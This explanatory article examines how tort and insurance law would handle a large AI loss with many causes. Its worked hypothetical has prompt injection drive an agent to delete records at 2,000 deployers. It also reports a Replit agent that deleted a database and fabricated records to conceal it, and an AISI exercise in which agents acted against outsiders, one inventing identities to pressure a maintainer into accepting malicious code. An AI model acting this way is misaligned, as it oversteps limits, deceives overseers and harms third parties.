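# Can Insurance Cover Catastrophic AI Losses With Many Causes?

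## How does liability insurance work, and what would a catastrophic AI loss look like to an insurer?

Insurance for harm caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is a new and unsettled part of the business insurance market. It deals with losses such as a contract lost because of a chatbot's false statement, or a database wiped by an AI agent, which is a system that plans and acts with little human oversight. Few insurers had such losses in mind when they drafted the policies now in force. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The report comes from a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from the market's growth, though its contributors include large insurers and academics.

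Unlike many small AI losses, a very large one probably would not have a single obvious culprit. The company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, the customer who switched off a safeguard and an outside attacker might each have done something necessary for the loss to occur. The companies involved would hold policies from different insurers on different terms. Two bodies of law would affect whether the victims get any money: tort law, which determines who owes compensation, and insurance law, which determines what each insurer promised.

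### What a business buys

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes to others, and often the cost of defending the claim. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as damaged property or lost income. If a hospital loses its patient records, first-party insurance may pay to restore them and replace the income lost from cancelled operations. If a patient is harmed because staff couldn't see her allergies, and she sues, the hospital claims on its liability insurance.

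Insurers sell separate liability policies for different kinds of claim. Commercial general liability insurance covers claims for bodily injury and property damage from a company's operations or products. Professional liability insurance (errors and omissions, or E&O, in the United States; professional indemnity in Britain) covers claims over mistakes in the services a company provides, and technology E&O is the version for makers of software and other technology. Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) covers claims that managers ran the company badly or misled investors. Cyber insurance covers data breaches, ransomware and network outages, and a single policy commonly covers both the company's own losses and its liability to others.

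Every policy has an insuring clause, which grants the cover, and exclusions, which remove parts of it. It also has a limit, the most the insurer will pay. A limit may apply to each claim or event (an "occurrence" in many policies), to the whole policy period (an aggregate limit), or both. The policyholder bears the first part of a loss. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance* (2018), a summary of American law that courts often consult but need not follow, distinguishes a deductible, which reduces what the insurer finally pays, from a self-insured retention, which the policyholder must pay before the insurer owes anything, including a defence.

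No single insurer wants to carry all of a very large company's risk, so these companies buy cover in layers. In 2017, the drug maker Merck had 26 property policies in three layers, which together covered up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a decision of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division. With liability policies, an upper layer normally pays only once the layer beneath it has paid out in full. If the lower insurer goes bankrupt, the upper insurer does not cover the amount the lower one fails to pay.

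Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance, which lets them write larger policies than their own capital would support. Claims against many different insurers can therefore end up with the same few reinsurers.

### Defending a claim and paying it

A liability insurer typically promises to pay covered judgments and settlements (the duty to indemnify) and to hire and pay the policyholder's lawyers (the duty to defend). The duty to defend is much broader. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the insurer must defend an entire lawsuit if any part of it rests on allegations that the policy would cover if true, however weak they look. An insurer that doubts the suit is covered can defend it under a "reservation of rights", a notice that preserves its right to contest coverage later. Defence costs don't count towards the policy limit unless the policy provides otherwise. Some policies contain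 no duty to defend, and the insurer instead reimburses the policyholder's legal costs.

Because the duty to defend depends on allegations, an insurer may owe no defence even if a jury later finds the company negligent. In *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), the Superior Court of Delaware, applying California law, held that the insurers of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had no duty to defend it against lawsuits over harm from its platforms. The policies covered accidents, and the complaints described only deliberate design choices. A jury in one of the lawsuits then found Meta negligent. The court stood by its ruling because the duty depended on what the complaints alleged and what the insurers knew when Meta submitted the claims, and because in California a company can be liable for negligence without an "accident" under its policy. Meta asked the Delaware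 Supreme Court to review the ruling, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). A plaintiff's choice of words can therefore decide whether an insurer funds an AI company's defence. The insurer is more likely to have to defend the company against a complaint about careless testing than one about a risk the company knowingly took.

An insurer that defends a claim usually also controls the defence. Open Casebook's *Liability Insurance*, a teaching text, reproduces the American Law Institute's justification for this, which is that in an ordinary case the insurer carries nearly all the financial risk and knows more about managing lawsuits. That justification is weaker when damages could exceed the policy limit or an exclusion might apply. Suppose a company with $50 million of cover faces a $20 billion claim. Once the $50 million looks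 lost, the insurer has little left to save by continuing to fight the claim, even though the company's survival is still at stake.

American law partly addresses this problem by requiring an insurer that unreasonably turns down a chance to settle to pay the full judgment that follows, even the part above the policy limit. The American Law Institute gives the example of an insurer that rejects a reasonable offer to settle for the policy's $1 million limit. The jury then awards $8 million. The insurer owes all of it, including $3 million in punitive damages that the policy excluded.

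### Who must prove what

When a policyholder and an insurer disagree, the policyholder must first show that the loss falls within the insuring clause. An insurer that relies on an exclusion must then prove that it applies. In the Merck case, the policies defined physical loss or damage to include the destruction or corruption of computer data. Merck could therefore show that losses from a malware attack fell within the insuring clause, and the dispute became whether the insurers could prove that an exclusion applied.

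Courts also tend to favour the policyholder, interpreting insuring clauses broadly and exclusions narrowly. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, has stated that where wording has two possible meanings, the one that favours cover must prevail. Under the American Law Institute's more conditional rule, a term is ambiguous if the language can reasonably have more than one meaning "when applied to the facts of the claim at issue". A court then adopts the meaning less favourable to the party that supplied the term, unless that party shows that a reasonable policyholder would not have understood it that way.

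Whether a clause is ambiguous depends on the facts of the claim, so a clause that was clear for employees and ordinary software can become ambiguous when an AI agent does the damage. The rule also works against the party that supplied the clause. That is usually the insurer, but a large company whose broker drafted the clause may get no help from the rule.

This generosity has limits. New Jersey's courts will not accept a far-fetched reading to create an ambiguity, and they enforce clear exclusions. Trade usage can also remove an apparent ambiguity. In one of the American Law Institute's illustrations, retail investors sue a stock exchange whose D&O policy excludes claims by its "customers". The exchange argues that its customers are brokers, not members of the public, but it loses because people in the securities business use the word for retail investors.

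The burden of proof may matter more for AI than for most risks because the evidence is poor. Trout and colleagues observe that without proper technical logs, it is often impossible to tell whether a fault lay in the underlying model or in how a customer configured the product. If nobody can tell, the party with the burden of proof loses. An insurer that excludes failures of the underlying model therefore has a strong reason to insist, before the policy starts, that its customers keep logs.

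### An invented loss

Suppose a model provider, a company that builds a general-purpose AI model on which others build products, ships an update that makes the model more likely to delete records. The provider's tests miss this. A software company has built a record-keeping agent on the model and given it permission to delete records. Some 2,000 hospitals and logistics firms, the deployers, use the agent in their own work. The agent can ask a person to approve each deletion, but many deployers have switched this step off because it slows their staff down. At the others, staff approve the deletions, which the agent describes as removing duplicates.

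An outside group plants instructions in documents that the agent will read. This technique is called prompt injection, and it works because the model follows text in a document as if it were an order. The instructions trigger deletions at all 2,000 deployers. One government later links the group to a foreign state. Recovery and lost business cost each deployer $10 million, or $20 billion in all, and some patients are injured because doctors treat them without their records.

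Nothing on this scale has happened, but some of the elements already exist. Trout and colleagues describe how a Replit coding agent, told not to make any changes, deleted a live database and then fabricated about 4,000 records to hide it. They also attribute more than 80 percent of business use to three model providers, so one flawed update could reach many companies at once. NotPetya, the malware that struck Merck in 2017, arrived through an update to Ukrainian accounting software that attackers had tampered with. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines in ninety seconds. No one has yet seen a major loss from malicious instructions spreading through large numbers of AI agents; by mid-2026 researchers had shown only that such attacks can work.

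Each actor's conduct was necessary to the hypothetical loss. If the provider had not shipped the update, the planted text would have failed; in this scenario, investigators later try it on the previous version and no records are deleted. If the software company had withheld permission to delete, the model could have done no harm. If the deployers had kept a person in the approval step, and that person had read the requests, the records would have survived. Without the attackers, there would have been no planted instructions for the model to follow. A single careful hospital among the deployers would have saved only its own $10 million, while the provider, the software company or the attackers could each have prevented the whole $20 billion loss.

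It is natural to ask next who caused the loss, but that runs together two questions with different answers:

- Who is liable? Tort law decides this, with its own tests for harm that has several causes.
- Whose policy pays? That depends on the wording of each contract of insurance, and on the rules for reading it.

A company can be liable and have no cover, which is the position Meta's insurers say it is in. A hospital can have cover for its own losses when nobody is liable to it at all. The questions do meet, since a first-party insurer that has paid a hospital can usually take over the hospital's claim and sue the software company or the provider. One $10 million loss may then pass through two insurers' books, though it remains one loss. The claims that would follow the deletions, and the policies they would test, look roughly like this:

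| Who claims | From whom | Policy in question |
|---|---|---|
| A deployer, for its own lost data and income | Its own insurer | Property or cyber |
| An injured patient | The hospital | Professional or general liability |
| The deployers | The software company | Technology E&O |
| The deployers and patients | The model provider | Technology E&O or general liability |
| Shareholders | Directors of the provider or the software company | D&O |

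### How large is a catastrophe?

The parties may also disagree about how many occurrences there were. Suppose the model provider's policy pays up to $50 million per occurrence and $100 million in aggregate, above a retention of $10 million per occurrence. If the update counts as one occurrence, the provider bears the first $10 million and the insurer pays the next $50 million. If there were 2,000 occurrences of $10 million each, each falls within the retention and the insurer pays nothing. If the retention were $1 million, the insurer would owe $9 million on each claim, and the twelfth claim would exhaust the aggregate limit. Under the American Law Institute's rule, all harm from the same act or event is a single occurrence, but the parties could still dispute whether the act was the update or each deletion. Trout and colleagues recall a similar dispute in which billions of dollars depended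 on whether the attacks on the two towers of the World Trade Center were one event or two.

Insurers use "catastrophic" to mean a rare and severe event that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. People who write about AI policy usually mean something far bigger, such as a terrorist attack with an engineered disease or an AI system that escapes human control. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, describe catastrophic risks with damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which may test the limits of what anyone can insure. Trout and colleagues call losses above $50 billion "societal-scale" to avoid confusion. Their comparisons include the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost roughly $150 billion.

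The $20 billion deletion is a catastrophe in the insurers' sense but falls short of the societal scale. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to be able to absorb losses in the low tens of billions, with some strain. That estimate is for the whole industry, but each insurer pays only on the policies it has sold. For a company that insures one of the hospitals, $10 million is a large claim, but of a familiar size. A company that insures 200 of the deployers could face $2 billion of losses at once, which is called accumulation risk. The claims against the model provider would exhaust almost any limit its liability insurer might have agreed to. The largest standalone AI policies that Trout and colleagues found had limits of $50 million, which would come to $25,000 each if divided equally among 2,000 deployers.

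## Who is legally liable when several actors contribute to an AI loss?

Whether the model provider, the software company and the hospitals owe anything for the deletions depends first on tort law. In the United States, this is mostly state law made by judges case by case, and few of the cases involve AI. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, analyses developers' liability under that law when their models cause large-scale harm or help people cause it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

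To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused her harm. The harm must also be of a kind the law compensates and be closely enough connected to the breach, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause.

### Carelessness and defects

Claimants suing the model provider would argue that a reasonable company tests an update for destructive behaviour before shipping it. They wouldn't have to explain what happened inside the model. In lawsuits over car design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the accident rates of its cars, and Ramakrishnan thinks similar evidence would work for AI. Replying that nobody could have predicted the deletions would do little to help the provider, since releasing a product with a serious risk that its maker can't control may itself be careless. A California statute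 also forbids defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously.

The software company gave the power to delete records to an agent that reads outsiders' documents, when it could have limited the agent to archiving records. The hospitals that switched off the approval step removed an existing safeguard. A hospital owes its patients a duty of care, but it has no obvious duty to the other 1,999 deployers.

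Proving carelessness can be slow and expensive even when a model has clearly malfunctioned. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, much as they already do when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Courts would have to extend negligence law to do this.

Claimants can also sue under product liability, some forms of which require proof of a defect but not of carelessness. Every business in the chain that sold the defective product can be liable, which here could include both the provider and the software company. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the ride-hailing app Lyft is one. In the litigation over social media addiction, a federal judge in California treated some design features of the platforms as products, while a California state judge ruled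 that the platforms were not products.

The first major ruling on AI chatbots favoured the claimant. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots. A federal judge in Florida held that a chatbot is a product. She let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) recounts. She also let the mother pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The same theory could be used against the model provider in the deletion case. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

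OpenAI now faces many similar claims. A California court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares those suits to the claims that Meta had recently settled. The *Garcia* ruling and the coordination order determine which claims may go forward and where, but not whether a developer has to pay.

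### Would the loss have happened anyway?

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's breach. A loss can have many but-for causes, and a defendant does not escape liability by showing that someone else also caused it.

To meet the legal test against the provider, the claimants must show that better testing would have found the problem and that the provider would then have fixed or withheld the update. Showing that the previous version of the model ignored the planted text is not enough, because the provider was careless in its testing, and shipping an update is not careless in itself. Gabriel Weil, lead author of *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, argues that the effect of better testing will be hard to prove because AI models are so opaque. He would therefore make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness.

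Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain chose not to turn back for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, yet the shipowner had to pay full damages. A later federal decision, *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), went further. If an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court may find that the act caused it. This is a good answer to Weil where the testing was plainly inadequate, but it helps claimants less when they can't get the testing records, most of which the provider holds.

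The hospitals that switched off the approval step have a better causation defence than one might expect. Staff at other hospitals approved the agent's misleading requests, so they can argue that their own staff would have done the same. If a jury agrees, switching off the step was careless but did not cause the loss.

When either of two causes would have been enough alone to produce a loss, neither passes the but-for test. Suppose two unrelated groups had planted instructions and either set would have wiped the records. Each group could argue that the loss would have happened anyway. Courts avoid this result by treating both as causes, often under the label "substantial factor". English courts sometimes apply a looser test, asking whether the breach made a "material contribution" to the harm.

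Causation is central to OpenAI's defence in *Raine*. The company says the teenager had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Investigators can't test what would have happened to a person without the chatbot. When a database agent causes a loss, they can rerun it on last month's model, provided somebody kept that model and the logs. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove which model the attackers used if its developer published it for anyone to download. The causation rules therefore give developers a reason to publish models this way, even though it is riskier.

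### When a later actor is a criminal, or merely careless

The provider and the software company would both argue that the attackers caused the loss. American courts often reject this argument when the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked such a crime. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. At the other extreme, courts have held that car dealers do not have to check whether their customers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into computers. He thinks it would be wrong to hold the developer liable simply because its model made the crime possible.

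The software company is closer to the laboratory than to the car dealer. Prompt injection is a familiar attack, and exposing a deletion tool to strangers' documents is dangerous largely because a stranger might plant an instruction. The provider could more easily contest liability by arguing that its tests should have caught accidental deletions, a different risk from sabotage. That argument is weaker if the provider knew its customers' agents would read untrusted text.

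Litigants also dispute how far a developer must anticipate its users' crimes. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. English law starts from a position more favourable to defendants, with no general duty to stop third parties from doing harm, but it makes exceptions, for instance where the defendant created the danger.

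When a later actor is careless, the earlier ones usually remain liable too. If the software company knew that busy hospitals were switching off the approval step, it would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. An earlier actor is less likely to be liable when the later one introduces the fault. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a sound model, retrains it badly to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. California's Supreme Court has similarly protected makers of sound components that someone else builds into a defective product. The provider in the deletion case can't rely on that rule if its own update was the flawed component.

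In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident with several contributing causes. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

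The institute had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models that developers had trained to behave well needed this instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, which suggests that the model made a difference as well as the set-up.

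If the maintainer had accepted the code, anyone it harmed would have had reason to sue both the tester and the developer. The developer might not have faced product liability, which in Ramakrishnan's view does not cover a model given to an outside party for testing, but the developer could still have been liable for negligence.

### Dividing one patient's damages

Suppose a patient suffers $4 million of harm because her doctors couldn't see her records. A jury assigns 40 percent of the responsibility to the provider, 30 percent to the software company, 10 percent to the hospital and 20 percent to the attackers, whom nobody can find.

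Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $4 million from any one liable defendant. If she collects it from the provider, the provider can claim contributions of $1.2 million from the software company and $400,000 from the hospital. The attackers' $800,000 share cannot be recovered, so the defendants bear it. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the patient receives $3.2 million and bears the attackers' share herself. If the software company is also bankrupt, she receives only $2 million.

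England generally applies joint and several liability when several wrongdoers cause a single, indivisible harm, and a 1978 statute lets courts divide the cost among them in whatever shares the court thinks just. Some American states have kept this rule, others apply it only to defendants above a certain share of fault, and others have largely abolished it. California keeps it for financial losses such as medical bills but not for pain and suffering. The American Law Institute recommends that a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone against a specific intentional wrong, such as a crime, should also be liable for the wrongdoer's share.

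Under these rules, a policyholder that was 10 percent responsible may owe 100 percent of the damages. An insurer that covers the hospital therefore also takes on some risk that the software company will go bankrupt.

Claimants can be at fault too. If a deployer switched off the approval step and sues for its own $10 million loss, its damages would fall in proportion to its responsibility, provided the jury finds that the step would have helped. In many states it would recover nothing if it was mostly to blame, and a few states still bar recovery by a claimant who was even slightly at fault.

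### Losses that are only financial

Tort law readily compensates a patient's physical injuries, but it is much less likely to compensate the deployers for their $20 billion in recovery costs and lost business. Under the economic loss rule, a defendant usually has no duty to protect others from purely financial harm unless it has a special relationship with them.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with two American cases. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller. The company that had hired the boat lost the use of it but could not recover, because the propeller belonged to someone else. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a careless audit, but could not recover from the accountants for their negligence.

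The rule does not bar claims for financial losses caused by damage to the claimant's own property. The deployers' negligence claims may therefore depend on whether deleted records count as damaged property, which courts have not settled. If they do, a hospital could seek the cost of restoring them and the income it lost while they were gone. If they don't, the hospital may have no negligence claim against the provider, with which it has no contract.

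The difference between losses that can be recovered and losses that can't can be small. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin*, an English case from 1973, contractors cut the power cable to a factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnaces and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on the batches it couldn't start while the power was off. By analogy, a logistics firm whose records vanished might recover the resulting losses, but a firm that lost no records and shut the agent down for a week as a precaution probably could not.

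A related version of the rule applies between companies that have a contract with each other. Courts often limit a disappointed buyer to its contract rights, reasoning that the parties could have bargained over the risk. This would make it harder for deployers to sue the software company for negligence.

Ramakrishnan believes the economic loss rule leaves an unjustified gap for AI agents. If a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds people, existing negligence law may give the victims no claim against the developer. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Wiping a company's records on a stranger's instructions could well qualify. Unless courts adopt that duty or treat data as property, the deployers will bear much of the $20 billion loss, even if the provider and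 the software company were at fault.

### Caps and indemnities

Contracts can reduce the claims further. Business software terms, including those for AI models, commonly cap the seller's total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year and exclude lost profits. Suppose each deployer pays the software company $100,000 a year. Under that cap, all 2,000 together could recover at most $200 million, or 1 percent of their losses. If the software company pays the provider $30 million a year under similar terms, it could recover only $30 million of that $200 million from the provider.

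An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. Model providers often indemnify their business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, and customers often indemnify the provider against claims that arise from how they use the model. A patient might therefore win damages from the provider, which could then demand the money from its customer, the software company. The provider can recover only as much as the software company's assets and insurance can cover.

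Contractual liability caps bind only those who agreed to them, so they don't limit what an injured patient can claim. Many American courts also refuse to enforce them against gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. English law forbids a business to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It also generally requires other limits in standard terms to be reasonable.

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike has relied on such a cap. Its faulty update of July 2024 disrupted Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers wrote that the contract limited the company's liability to the single-digit millions. Delta sued in Georgia for gross negligence and other claims, and in May 2025 a judge let most of them proceed.

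### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, which settles a question that divides American courts. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

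A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but national courts must sometimes presume the defect or the causal link. They must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, courts must presume causation if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions.

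Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a third party's contribution does not reduce what they owe. A patient in Europe could therefore recover in full from the provider even though the attackers contributed to her injury. The provider could not exclude its liability to her by contract, and it remains responsible for defects in updates it controls.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and it leaves out the deployers' main losses. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and financial loss on its own. The patients would benefit from the new rules, but the hospitals and logistics firms would have to rely on their contracts and national law.

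A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped the deployers where national law let them sue for fault. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims based on fault remain subject to each country's own rules of proof. This makes liability especially uncertain when the model comes from abroad. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. The local company's liability for bad advice may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

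## Would a policy that does not mention AI pay?

A policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI can still cover a loss that AI causes. If a hospital's insurer has promised to pay for injuries from careless treatment, that promise doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI agent deleted the patient's records. Insurers call this silent AI cover. The insurer has not charged for the risk, and the policyholder can't be sure of the cover until it makes a claim.

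### The precedent of silent cyber cover

Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. Merck, for example, claimed for the NotPetya attack under its property policies. In *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), Britain's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, distinguished "affirmative" cyber cover, which a policy expressly grants, from "non-affirmative" or silent cover, which a policy neither expressly grants nor excludes. The regulator told insurers to reduce their unintended exposure and suggested charging for the risk, excluding it or setting specific limits. It also expected them to test whether they could withstand cyber losses of a severity expected only once in 200 years.

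Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share large and unusual risks, went further by requiring every policy to explicitly include or exclude cyber cover. Dunn (2019) announced the rule in *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*. It applied first to property policies starting in 2020. Lloyd's completed the last stage in July 2021, according to its *Non Affirmative cyber* (2022).

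This clean-up already affects AI losses. The Lloyd's definition of cyber risk includes accidents and lost data as well as attacks, so it easily includes an AI agent wiping a database. A property policy that excludes cyber losses may therefore exclude the deletions without mentioning AI, and a cyber policy may cover them. Tom Hughes of the International Underwriting Association, a London trade body, told a conference in June 2026 that the common definitions of a computer system in cyber policies are certain to include generative AI as businesses now use it (Insurance Times, 2026).

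However, many AI losses do not involve a cyber incident such as a breach or outage. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice, or a hiring tool can reject applicants because of their race. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) warns businesses not to assume that cyber insurance covers such claims. It also cites a survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals reported that their clients had already had losses linked to AI. In May 2026, a senior Lloyd's executive said that underwriters do not always make clear whether they intend cyber policies to cover liability to others (Wells, 2026, *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*).

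Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* doubts that the remedy for silent cyber will work for AI, because AI risk may be too different. Some insurers have begun to add AI exclusions, but a claim under a policy without one must still meet the policy's ordinary conditions.

### Was there an accident?

General liability policies usually cover injury or damage only if an "occurrence" caused it, and they usually define an occurrence as an accident. The Meta ruling depended on this definition. Meta faces about 3,400 complaints on behalf of individual children, about 1,700 by school districts and local governments, and claims by 43 states. The plaintiffs allege that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to hold children's attention, and that addiction, depression and self-harm followed.

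Applying California law, the Superior Court of Delaware first asked whether the complaints alleged anything other than deliberate conduct. The judge looked at the alleged facts, so calling the conduct negligent was not enough. Whether Meta meant to hurt anyone did not matter either. In one precedent, *Ghukasian v. Aegis Security Insurance* (2022), a woman hired contractors to cut down trees on land that she wrongly believed was hers. There was no accident, because the contractors did what she had hired them to do. If one of them had dropped a chainsaw, that could have been an accident. The judge's comparable example for a company was a misprint in an advertisement. Meta could not point to anything similar in the complaints, which described features it had chosen in order to increase engagement.

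The judge then asked whether an unexpected and independent event had come between the deliberate act and the harm. Meta argued that its users' harmful posts were such an event. It relied on *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer*, a 2018 decision in which the California Supreme Court treated an employer's negligent hiring as an occurrence after an employee sexually assaulted a child. The judge thought Meta was more like the opioid distributor McKesson, which had failed to persuade a federal appeals court that doctors, pharmacists and users were the more immediate cause of addiction. Meta had allegedly built its platforms to deliver other people's posts, so harmful posts were not an independent event.

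Lawyers who represent policyholders have criticised the ruling. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026) points out that most courts treat a deliberate act as an occurrence if its result was unexpected and unintended. The firm also sees no clear reason to treat deliberate design choices in software differently from those in any other product. A ladder manufacturer deliberately chooses the thickness of its rungs, but if one snaps, its general liability insurer would normally defend the manufacturer. Taken literally, the judge's reasoning could remove cover for many design defects, which are among the main things these policies insure.

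The insurers could answer that no ladder maker wants its rungs to snap, whereas Meta allegedly wanted children to spend as much time as possible on its platforms, which is what harmed them. This difference is real and would leave most defective products insured, but the judge did not rely on it alone. He treated "voluntary business decisions" as deliberate conduct, and most product designs are such decisions.

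The ruling may not last. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), the same judge entered a partial final judgment so that Meta could appeal without delay. Chubb, one of the insurers, wants Meta to repay defence costs that Chubb has already covered, and that claim is on hold pending the appeal. Google has won the right to argue a similar dispute with its insurers in a California court, according to Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*. A judge there may read California's precedents differently from the Delaware judge.

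### What the ruling implies for a model provider

Claims over chatbots are the most exposed to this reasoning. A suit filed in March 2026, *Gavalas v. Google*, alleges that conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot contributed to a user's suicide. If a complaint like this alleges that the company made its chatbot emotionally engaging to keep people talking, the insurer can describe the case in almost the same words as Meta's. *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, by Saxe Doernberger & Vita, another law firm that acts for policyholders, says courts have yet to settle whether harm from AI counts as an accident. It notes that policyholders may argue that the harm was an accident because they did not expect it. The Delaware judge rejected that argument, at least under California law.

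The provider in the deletion case has a better argument. It shipped the update deliberately, but nobody there chose to make the model delete more records. The extra deletions were an unwanted side effect that its tests missed, which is closer to the misprint than to Meta's features. The insurer would cite the tree-cutting case and reply that the provider released the update it meant to release and was only mistaken about whether it was safe.

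The outcome could depend on what the provider knew. In another California case that the Delaware judge cited, a contractor laid carpet tiles over a floor despite knowing that moisture might come through. The contractor had underestimated the risk, but the court held that the resulting damage was not an accident. If an engineer at the provider had reported unexplained deletions before the update's release, the insurer would cite the carpet case to argue that the damage from the update was not an accident either.

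The provider could also argue that the attackers were the unexpected, independent event. But evidence that the attack was foreseeable would strengthen the victims' negligence claim and weaken the provider's insurance claim. A complaint that clearly shows the danger of prompt injection might therefore help the victims win a judgment and also help the insurer avoid paying it. Foreseeability can't defeat cover in every case, since negligence law is largely about foreseeable harm, and the employer in *Ledesma* had allegedly been negligent too. The Delaware judge conceded that *Ledesma* gives no clear rule for deciding which events count as unforeseen.

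### Is deleted data damaged property?

Even if the deletions were an accident, a general liability policy covers only certain kinds of harm. Standard American policies define property damage as physical injury to tangible property, or loss of use of tangible property. Yost, Glad and Barker recount that the industry's drafters added the word "tangible" decades before the internet, to confine the cover to things people can touch. In 2001 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard forms, added that "electronic data is not tangible property". The standard form also now excludes damages arising from lost, corrupted or inaccessible data, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015). Businesses can buy some of this cover back on a separate ISO form.

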